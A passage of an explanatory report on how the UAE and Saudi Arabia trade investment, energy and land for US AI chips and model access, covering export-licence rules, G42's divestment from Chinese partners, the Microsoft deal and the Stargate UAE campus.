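# How the UAE and Saudi Arabia trade capital, energy and land for access to frontier AI

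## What is being exchanged, and between whom

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want lasting access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the computing power to train and run them. They have money to invest, cheap energy and land to build on. The United States controls the export of the advanced chips that do the computing and is home to several of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Since 2023 the two sides have been negotiating how much capital, energy and land the Gulf states will provide and how much access to chips and models they will get in return. The negotiations also involve political alignment, because American officials want the Gulf states to keep Chinese technology companies at a distance.

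The Gulf governments want a place in the world economy after oil. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes how they hope to become the third centre of AI after the United States and China, and mentions speculation that they also meant the deals to keep Washington committed to their defence. American motives conflict. Winter-Levy (2025) explains in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* that exports earn money for US companies and draw wavering states away from China. But US officials want physical control of AI to stay with the United States and its closest allies if it turns out to be the decisive military and economic technology of the coming years.

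### The parties

Companies in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, handle most of the Emirati side of the bargain. The leading AI company there is G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser (Fortune, 2024). G42's board includes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Microsoft supplies G42 and owns a minority stake in it.

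Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), gave G42 two technology companies in 2020 in exchange for a minority stake, according to Khan's *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*. One was Khazna, which builds and runs data centres. G42 and the telecoms group e& merged their data-centre businesses into Khazna in 2022, and e& later agreed to sell its 40 percent stake for $2.2 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UAE telco e& to sell its stake in Khazna Data Centers*. In March 2025, Khazna (2025) named G42 as its majority shareholder and the American private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX as minority shareholders.

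MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment company for AI, puts much of its money abroad. By September 2025 it had backed the American firms OpenAI and xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Joins Silver Lake in Deal for Intel's Altera* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoon, who advises on the country's security and chairs the company seeking the chips, also chairs MGX, which makes it easy to bargain over security, chips and investment at once.

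Saudi Arabia has put its effort into a single company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025. Since 1 November 2026, PIF has owned 51 percent of Humain and Aramco, the state oil company, has owned 49 percent. Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* that Aramco would pay the $2.6 billion into Humain during 2026 and add computing and digital assets. Humain plans to have three gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. The industry describes a data centre's size by the electrical power it can supply, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.

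On the American side, Nvidia designs the chips that both Gulf countries want most. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the intended user of Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of a five-gigawatt campus that the US and UAE governments announced in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale, and they can bring their own chips to the Gulf as well as sell services there. These companies mostly want to sell, but all of them need the consent of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.

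### Owning chips, using a model, holding the weights

"Access to AI" can mean quite different things, and a good deal of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

A company that owns advanced AI chips decides who uses them. It can train its own model, run someone else's or rent the chips out. US export rules limit this control, though, because they cover resale abroad and transfers within the importing country as well as the first shipment.

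Using a model over a network takes far less infrastructure. A ministry in Riyadh can send questions to a model running in Texas without having its own chips or power station. But the ministry has very little control, because the company that operates the model can raise the price, alter the model or close the account.

Then there are model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, given enough chips, and the developer has no practical way to take the copy back. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep those of their best models private.

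Having a data centre on its soil guarantees a country none of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the cybersecurity and use the computing power. For Stargate UAE, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its directory of large data centres, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. Under that arrangement, the UAE gets rental income, the hardware, legal jurisdiction over the site and some control over the electricity supply, but not OpenAI's weights. A copy of the weights has to be on the servers for a model to run there, and Just Security warns that theft may become harder to prevent as US oversight loosens. But hosting a copy gives the host no right to use it, and unless the contract says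 otherwise, Emirati customers reach the model over a network like customers anywhere else.

Chips give a country one legitimate way to obtain model weights, by training a model at home. Just Security reports that Gulf officials expected the best Nvidia chips to let G42 and Humain do this. The two companies would also need researchers and data, which export licences don't provide.

One-state dominance means that one country controls the most capable AI and sets the terms on which others get it. It can exist even when other countries own chips, host data centres and use the best models every day, as long as the dominant country can change those terms.

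### How an export licence works

An export licence is permission from the US government to send a controlled item to a named buyer abroad. The exporter applies to BIS, stating what the goods are, who will take final delivery (the "ultimate consignee") and who will use them (the "end users"). Most of the time goes into the review. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS estimates that an application takes only 29.7 minutes to submit.

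Before applying for a licence, the exporter checks whether the item needs one for that destination. That depends on the chip's technical class and on which lists, called Country Groups, the country appears in. Group D:4, for example, covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The exporter then looks for a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without an individual licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a narrow one, for which the destination, item, intended use and users must all qualify, and the parties must keep records to prove it.

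If no exception fits, officials judge the application under a published policy, which may call for a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. They can also attach conditions to an approval, and these may go well beyond the hardware. The Commerce Department used licences for Emirati data centres to limit remote access from China, where customers could otherwise use the chips over a network. A rule covering only shipments would miss a Chinese customer who rents computing time in Abu Dhabi but receives no chips.

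### The rules up to May 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, with China as the target. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, extended the licence requirement to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* lists the affected countries, including all six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE).

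China was still the reason for the rule. According to Winter-Levy, US officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips through foreign cloud services, or building data centres under shell companies in countries that could still import them. The rule was lenient towards the Gulf on paper, since applications for most countries outside D:5 had a presumption of approval unless the buyer had a headquarters or parent company in a D:5 country or Macau. But officials could still ask for concessions while a buyer waited, and G42 got its licences only after months of negotiation, in which it gave up its Chinese hardware and investments and took Microsoft as a partner.

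The deal-by-deal approach was unpopular. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued general rules, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (or AI Diffusion Rule), which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies kept essentially unrestricted access to US chips, adversaries remained barred from buying them, and nearly every other country faced a limit on imports. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* lists Saudi Arabia and the UAE in this middle tier.

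The limit for a middle-tier country was roughly 50,000 advanced AI chips through 2027, and a government could double it by reaching an agreement with the United States. A company could also apply to become a "validated end user", a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance, and receive its own allocation outside the national limit. G42 could have applied, but it would have had to make verifiable security commitments and promise not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. American hyperscalers could get a broader version of this status, valid in most of the world, if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Under these rules, the Gulf states could have hosted American-run data centres fairly easily but would have found it harder to own large numbers of chips.

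The rule would also have introduced the first US export controls on model weights, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes. Their immediate reach was small because, as Winter-Levy points out, no model at the time met the threshold and models with published weights were exempt.

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the whole scheme. Their most serious argument was that middle-tier countries would turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Biden officials answered that they saw no evidence China could export AI chips in large numbers, given how many it was still importing and smuggling for its own use. The limits never took effect, so the dispute was never settled.

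On 13 May 2025, on the eve of President Trump's visit to the Gulf and two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have burdened American companies and reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it. BIS promised a replacement, but in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to write one.

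Gulf officials expected the chips to follow, but they did not arrive soon, because the rescission removed the tiers and limits and left the older licence requirement in place. According to the Federal Register text, US regulations still specified a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, but BIS chose to enforce it only for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau. Both the UAE and Saudi Arabia were back to case-by-case approval, and the Commerce Department did not authorise Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain until November 2025. The UAE remained in D:4 until July 2026, when a new rule moved it out of that group and exempted certain named buyers from chip licences. The rule made no such change for Saudi Arabia.

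### Chips, megawatts and dollars

Announcements about Gulf AI describe projects in chips, megawatts or dollars, but rarely in all three. Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE can be used to convert between these units. It states computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's mix of chips.

| | First two buildings, projected for December 2026 | Full gigawatt, projected for January 2028 |
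|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| H100-equivalents | 253,000 | 2,021,000 |
| Capital cost | $7.6 billion | $37.9 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 1,265 | about 2,020 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $30,000 | about $19,000 |

All the figures in the table are projections, since Epoch AI's page still showed no computing power running at the site on 18 November 2026. The last two rows are simple division. The cost per megawatt stays at about $38 million, while the computing power per megawatt rises by 60 percent in a little over a year, presumably because the later buildings would hold newer chips. A project's size in megawatts is therefore a decent guide to its cost, but a poor guide to its computing power unless one knows when the chips will be installed.

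Counts of actual chips are less certain. Just Security estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre. By Epoch AI's ratio for 2026, each Blackwell chip would then be worth about 3.6 H100s, which is probably too many. Part of the gap may arise because Epoch AI counts only the power for computing equipment, while other figures may include cooling and the rest of the building.

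Stargate UAE's first two buildings alone would have roughly five times the computing power of the 50,000 chips in the Diffusion Rule's national limit, if those chips were H100s. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, Aramco's $2.6 billion would pay for roughly 70 megawatts. Humain's three gigawatts would cost about $114 billion, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere. One possible source is a public share sale. Humain was preparing for one in September 2026, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), but had not set a date or size.

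## How G42 gave up Chinese hardware

To get American chips, the UAE first gave up G42's ties to China. Between November 2023 and April 2024, the company sold its shares in Chinese firms, promised to remove its Chinese equipment and took on Microsoft as an investor. American officials were still arguing in 2025 about whether G42 had really changed sides.

### G42's Chinese connections

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and computing company under US sanctions, supplied G42 with equipment. Its engineers also had free access to Abu Dhabi's most sensitive technology sites while they designed large AI training centres, according to Wired's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune* (2025). During the Covid pandemic, G42 agreed with the Chinese genetics company BGI to create one of the world's largest testing centres. The Wire China reported that a G42 subsidiary, Presight AI, sold surveillance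 software to police forces and partnered with the Singapore arm of Tongdun Technology, another Chinese firm. G42 also held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and in xFusion and Honor, two hardware makers that Huawei had sold.

American suspicion extended to G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. He was born in China, studied in Hawaii and became chief technology officer of the American software company MicroStrategy. In 2015 he moved to the UAE to run the AI division of DarkMatter. DarkMatter hired former employees of the US National Security Agency and helped the Emirati authorities spy on activists and journalists, according to Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided…* (2026), which summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019. Fortune (2023) reported that Xiao has confirmed he gave up his US citizenship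 to become an Emirati.

### The choice Washington demanded

American pressure began months before it became public. In the spring of 2023 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the UAE would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. When Tahnoon came to the United States in June, officials gave him a list of demands, including an independent audit of G42 to confirm its break with Chinese partners, and he agreed. Estevez later returned to Abu Dhabi and concluded that G42 was keeping its promises. Others in the administration doubted it, so the White House asked the CIA for its own assessment. This account comes from Wall Street Journal reporting as relayed by Nasha Niva, not from published documents.

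The New York Times made the matter public on 27 November 2023, when it reported that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had spoken to Sheikh Tahnoon about G42's work with Chinese companies. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, US officials feared that G42 could pass advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. The intelligence assessments behind these fears are classified, so outsiders cannot judge their strength. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, told the Times that G42 was complying fully with regulations and trying to work with Microsoft to replace older infrastructure, including Chinese hardware.

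In early December, Peng Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said (Fortune, 2023). He presented the decision as one a commercial company had to make "for better or worse".

By then G42 had apparently sold its Chinese shares. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* (2025) quotes a senior G42 representative as saying that the company had "willingly" disposed of its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. The report's researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, and the UAE government paid some of their travel costs but had no say in the text. In February 2024 G42's investment arm, 42X Fund, said publicly that it had "divested from all its investments in China", but it would not discuss individual deals. The Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease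 US* (2024) cites two people with knowledge of the sale who said it included the ByteDance shares. That stake is often valued at about $100 million, which is an estimate by the data provider PitchBook.

None of this satisfied Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a letter dated 3 January 2024 and released six days later, he asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to investigate G42 and consider putting it and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). Exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to a listed company, so listing could have cut G42 off from Microsoft, Dell and other American suppliers.

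Gallagher alleged that G42 still had "active relationships" with Huawei and BGI. He also wrote that Xiao was connected with a network of companies that supported the Chinese military. Some of his footnotes cite public press reports, but the claims about Xiao's network rest on documents that the committee reviewed but did not attach.

G42 called any such suggestion "unfounded and irresponsible" and said that it obeyed all applicable laws, according to The National (2024), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. It described its Chinese partnerships as normal for a global technology company. EnterpriseAM reported G42 as adding that its strategy in advanced technologies "since 2022" had been to align fully with American partners and not deal with Chinese companies. That date is hard to reconcile with other evidence, since G42 held its Chinese shares until November 2023 and one of its executives still described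 the replacement of Chinese hardware as work in progress at the end of that month. Perhaps the company meant that it had decided on the change in 2022 and needed time to carry it out.

### The Microsoft deal

In mid-April 2024, after groundwork by American officials, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. At White House meetings in 2023, national security aides had asked technology executives how to draw foreign companies closer to the United States, especially those China was also courting. Raimondo then travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* (2024). "You cannot be both in China's camp and our camp," she told the paper, speaking of emerging technology.

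Microsoft (2024) set out the commercial terms. Its investment gave it a minority stake in G42 and gave Brad Smith a seat on G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for training developers. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) pointed out that Microsoft stood to get much of its investment back as G42 paid for Azure. G42's executives told the CSIS researchers that they had originally wanted a partnership with Microsoft, not an investment.

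The security terms are in a separate contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is between the two companies despite its name. They drafted it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments and used it to give both governments assurances, but Raimondo said that the governments had signed no accord of their own. According to Microsoft (2025), the agreement covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and checks on who the customers are.

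The New York Times reported more specific terms. G42 could not use the technology for surveillance, needed permission to share it with other governments or militaries, and had to stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment. Microsoft could audit how G42 used the technology. This left much of the policing to a company that owned part of G42 and was selling it cloud services. Microsoft had strong reasons to avoid a scandal, but it also stood to profit if G42 succeeded.

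Microsoft's announcement does not mention Huawei, and the companies had not published the safeguards by late May 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). A lawmaker complained at the time that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing from the administration. Microsoft has since said it consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses while drafting the agreement, and changed it in response. Both accounts may be true, since being consulted by a company is different from being briefed by the administration.

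The deal did not deliver any chips to G42, but it let the company use advanced chips in Microsoft's data centre in the UAE and sell services that ran on them. Raimondo said that the deal "does not authorize the transfer of artificial intelligence, or AI models, or GPUs" (the chips at issue). Smith told Reuters that a second phase might include exports of chips and even model weights, but he gave no firm date for it (The Japan Times, 2024).

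### Selling a connection to a rival

This exchange worked because G42 owned Huawei equipment that the United States wanted it to remove. To G42, this was ordinary infrastructure that other suppliers could replace. American officials valued its removal more highly because they feared diversion, the passing of controlled chips to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow, and wanted to take a customer away from China. A company that had always bought American equipment would have had no such concession to offer. International Intrigue's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE AI firm after secret US government talks* said at the time that the UAE had arguably used China as leverage to get better technology from a wary United States.

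How much the break cost G42 is unclear. One G42 representative told CSIS that the company was scrapping Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that a sizeable part had already lost much of its value. The Wall Street Journal put the figure at $150 million for Huawei equipment alone. The higher figure may be the original price of all the Chinese hardware and the lower one the remaining value of the Huawei equipment, but the gap is still more than elevenfold. Giving up the shares cost G42 little, since it presumably received something for them. G42 also had new running expenses. One of its executives complained to CSIS that costs were "too high at the moment due to compliance" and that customers were leaving for companies with looser controls.

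After G42 had scrapped the servers and sold the shares, it could not offer to do so again in exchange for the next shipment of chips. It could still hint at going back, or at least remind Washington that China had something to offer. In June 2024, Peng Xiao gave American officials a presentation on the technology of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek at Sheikh Tahnoon's estate in McLean, Virginia. He argued that it could soon endanger America's lead if the United States did not work with G42. The officials disagreed about whether to believe him, seven months before DeepSeek's new model shocked Silicon Valley.

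Going back to Chinese suppliers would have been difficult because China could not make enough advanced chips. A Microsoft executive also told the CSIS researchers that a customer who had settled into an American cloud would find it very hard to leave. The researchers were sceptical of this, since large AI companies have the engineers to move between systems. G42 was already spreading its orders among chip suppliers, but the ones it named, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are American and subject to the same export controls.

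Other Emirati companies, however, still worked with Chinese suppliers. An Emirati official told the CSIS researchers that his government hesitated to decouple further until Washington explained what it would take to move up the US list of countries. The US had been slow to reward the first concession, and the UAE seems to have wanted terms agreed before making another.

Access to American chips came slowly in return. Microsoft counts its chip licences in A100s, an older Nvidia chip with roughly a third of the computing power of an H100.

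| US approval | Company receiving the chips | Quantity | Time since Xiao's December 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Biden, reportedly late 2024 | Microsoft | 21,500 A100-equivalents (about 7,000 H100-equivalents) | About a year |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | 60,400 A100-equivalents (about 19,000 H100-equivalents) | 21 months |
| November 2025 | G42 | 35,000 GB300 chips | 23 months |

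The first two rows come from Microsoft, except for the first row's date, which comes from CSIS. The third row comes from Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* (2026). Even if each GB300 counted as only one H100, G42's allocation would exceed Microsoft's two allocations combined.

In the first year, G42 gained a powerful shareholder, use of Microsoft's computing power and a customer for three new data centres totalling 160 megawatts. It also stayed off the Entity List, which may have been the most valuable benefit. It had to wait almost two years for permission to buy its own advanced chips.

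The break with China was probably necessary for all these licences, but it cannot fully explain them. Microsoft attributes its first licences "in no small measure" to its own work on the security conditions. By the time G42 received its licence, Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden, and the UAE had offered much more than the removal of Huawei's equipment.

### How complete was the break?

G42 removed Chinese equipment. Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that Microsoft staff had visited G42's sites and seen workers strip out and discard Huawei hardware. But Microsoft is an investor in G42, and its account does not show how much Chinese equipment was left.

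The CIA's role is better evidence that the pressure worked, and also that G42's assurances were not enough. John Gannon, a senior CIA officer, went to Abu Dhabi as station chief in 2023, under cover of a post at the US embassy. For more than six months he gathered information on G42 while telling Sheikh Tahnoon what the company had to change. Peng Xiao promised that Americans could inspect G42's data centres and question its employees. When US intelligence found facts that contradicted Xiao's assurances, Gannon raised them privately with him or with the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared, according to Nasha Niva's summary. The specific assurances that the intelligence contradicted are not public.

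Raimondo, one of the officials who approved the Microsoft deal, said in April 2024 that "we have been extensively briefed" and that she and her colleagues were comfortable with the agreement. Less enthusiastic officials told The New York Times anonymously that the pressure had produced some results, but that they still worried about less visible ties between G42 and China.

In July 2024 two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, made a stronger accusation in a letter to Sullivan (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, and that some of those entities were working to evade US sanctions and export controls, but they gave no examples. They asked for a formal intelligence assessment before the deal went ahead, and noted that the UAE's president had just discussed cooperation on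 AI in Beijing. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that month that the administration had not yet decided whether to allow Nvidia's H100 chips into the UAE.

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees. CSIS concluded that this looked more like a reorganisation than a true sale, and Senate Democrats wrote in 2026 that G42 had reportedly tried to obscure its ties to Beijing. If Bloomberg's report is right, 42X Fund's statement that it had divested was accurate for the fund itself, but Sheikh Tahnoon still had influence over the shares' new owner. CSIS also mentions a Lunate fund that tracks Chinese and Hong Kong stocks such as Alibaba and Xiaomi, but this adds little evidence, since investors all over the world hold the same shares through index funds.

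How much the transfer to Lunate matters depends on what the United States wanted from the sale. A small, passive stake in ByteDance gave neither G42 nor Lunate an obvious way to send American chips to China. But if the United States wanted Abu Dhabi's leadership to show that it had chosen a side, selling the stake to a sister company was a poor way to do so.

Huawei's position in Emirati telecoms is much better documented, because the companies advertise it. The state-owned telecoms group e& launched a computing platform for 5G networks with Huawei in March 2022, a few months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024, while G42 was telling the press that it had left China behind, e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks and data centres. At the time, e& still held its stake in Khazna, which was building Microsoft's data centres in the country.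 Huawei and Microsoft had also reportedly both signed up as customers of the same solar-powered data centre in Dubai.

None of this broke G42's promises, which covered only G42. One Emirati official told the CSIS researchers that decoupling was the right word for "that isolated part of our economy" that deals with sensitive American technology. Another called a complete break with China "anathema" to the country's policymakers. The UAE government put its non-oil trade with China at $82 billion in 2023.

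China hardly protested. CSIS found this odd because China had retaliated against other countries that removed its equipment, and wondered whether the two governments had a quiet understanding. Beijing may instead have cared more about the rest of its business with the UAE. After the Wall Street Journal published its investigation in July 2026, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded with a commentary critical of Washington. *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026) accused the United States of using national security as a pretext for unfair competition and claimed that American spies had found only normal business between G42 and China. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the facts that Gannon reportedly had to raise with Xiao.

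The Financial Times published the most serious allegation on 25 October 2025. It reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology, which China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* (2025). The Financial Times's sources were unnamed people familiar with the intelligence. They did not establish whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China…* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, described G42's involvement as unconfirmed. The Senate Banking Democrats wrote in their report that G42 had reportedly supplied "U.S. technology", whereas Middle East Eye's summary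 of the Financial Times story describes the technology as G42's own.

The intelligence dates from 2022, so it cannot show that G42 broke the promises it made in 2023. But it makes the company's claim to have aligned itself with American partners "since 2022" harder to believe, unless the transfer came earlier. FDD urged the Trump administration to review the matter and consider suspending further technology transfers to the UAE. Twenty-five days after the story appeared, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy its 35,000 chips.

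## The 2025 UAE campus agreement and what has been built

G42's licence for 35,000 chips grew out of a much larger deal. On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, which would be the largest outside the United States. By December 2026 G42 had completed two buildings there, with capacity for 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the planned total.

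### What the two governments announced

Most of the public terms come from the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1…* (2025). G42 would build the campus on ten square miles (26 square kilometres) and operate it with several American companies, starting with a one-gigawatt data centre. The campus would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of Abu Dhabi, and American hyperscalers could serve them from there with little network delay.

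The governments also agreed to reserve the chips' computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and promised better "Know-Your-Customer" checks, which require a cloud provider to establish who its clients are. G42 might qualify as an approved provider, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned only American operators. He said US companies would run the data centres and offer "American-managed cloud services throughout the region".

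The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) followed a day later. It required the first gigawatt to meet US security standards. Under the framework, the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress.

Neither statement included a number of chips or a timetable for licences. The UAE had public American support for the campus, but the Commerce Department could still decide each licence application individually.

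### The chip numbers in the press

The well-known figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from journalists' unnamed sources. Two days before the unveiling, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027, with one-fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. Its sources warned that the terms could still change. In a story carried by Malay Mail (2025), Reuters then described a preliminary agreement with the same numbers. Its two sources said the agreement would start in 2025 and last at least through 2027, possibly until 2030.

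| Term | Status |
|---|---|
| A five-gigawatt campus, starting with one gigawatt | Official, both governments |
| G42 builds the campus and operates it with US companies | Official, US statement |
| Computing power only for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Official, US statement |
| A working group within 30 days | Official, UAE statement |
| Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year | Press only (Hawkins and colleagues; Malay Mail) |
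| One-fifth for G42, the rest for US companies | Press only (the same two reports) |
| Through 2027, possibly until 2030 | Press only; the extension appears in Malay Mail |

The Senate Banking Democrats' 2026 report repeats these numbers from Reuters, so it doesn't independently confirm them. A public remark by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, is better evidence for the split. He said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg story. A four-fifths share would fit that description.

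According to the same story, American officials had at one point planned, before Trump's trip, to approve about 100,000 chips a year for the whole country. In the final deal, G42's share alone came to that amount. Some officials thought that the United States had received too little in return for the increase, particularly on China, and that the agreement's security conditions were not detailed enough.

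Maccioni (2025) reported for Reuters in October 2025 that the campus deal was still not final because of security concerns about the UAE's ties to China. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, a newsletter analysis from the week of the announcement, had overstated the deal by calling the 500,000 chips a "guaranteed import quota".

### Who does what at Stargate UAE

A week after the unveiling, six companies announced that they would build the first gigawatt and call it Stargate UAE. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, describes how the work is divided. G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and security. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner, but the announcement lists no specific task for it. G42 said it would pay for the buildings, according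 to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). G42's subsidiary Khazna is the developer.

At that point the partners had a firm plan only for the first 200 megawatts. The other four gigawatts of the campus were even further off. In October 2025 G42's Talal Al Kaissi said the company was "in deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about that remaining capacity. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) named Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD among the companies in advanced talks with G42.

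The announcement did not specify who would own the chips. Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner, but says on the same page that G42, Oracle or both might acquire them. A later remark by Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, suggests it will be G42. In May 2026 he said that the United States had approved chips in November 2025 to "enable" the campus, and G42 was the Emirati company that received a licence that month.

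Suppose a rack of GB300s in a hall in Abu Dhabi runs OpenAI's models. If Oracle owns the rack, G42 earns rent for the hall, and Oracle decides what happens to the chips when OpenAI no longer needs them. If G42 owns it, G42 can find the next customer or train its own models, within the limits of the export rules. According to the South China Morning Post, part of the UAE's strategy is to develop language models and export them to countries that ChatGPT and its Western competitors serve poorly. G42 cannot use Oracle's chips for this if it is only the landlord.

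Ownership also affects which country's law applies to the data. The Cloud Act, a 2018 US law, requires American technology companies to hand over customers' information when subpoenaed in a criminal investigation, even if they store it abroad. The UAE saw this as a threat to its control over its data, and G42's work on secure data centres began partly as a response, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The US has a weaker claim to data on chips that G42 owns, though perhaps not much weaker where Oracle and OpenAI run the system.

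Whoever owns the advanced chips also bears the loss in their value as faster ones appear. Unless a contract or an insurer covers it, the owner also bears the risk that the tenant leaves early or that a missile hits the building. A state fund that wants a lasting place in the AI economy may accept this, but a company interested only in rent might prefer to let Oracle buy the hardware.

American officials preferred the opposite, for reasons of control. A few weeks after Trump's trip, Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips as long as approved American companies ran both the data centre and the cloud service. G42 could therefore own chips but not operate them alone. Stargate UAE would meet this condition, since G42 would probably be the owner and two American companies would be the operators.

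### From the agreement to the first chips

For about four months after the ceremony, the Commerce Department issued no licences to export Nvidia chips to the UAE. Officials in Washington disagreed about how quickly to act. Sacks argued that the Biden administration had driven Gulf countries towards China and that quick sales would keep Chinese suppliers out. Huawei was looking for customers in the UAE, but Bloomberg found that it was offering only a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips, plus remote access to better systems in China, and had made little headway by July 2025. Some of Sacks's colleagues concluded from the small offer that Huawei had little capacity to compete and that the United States could therefore take its time.

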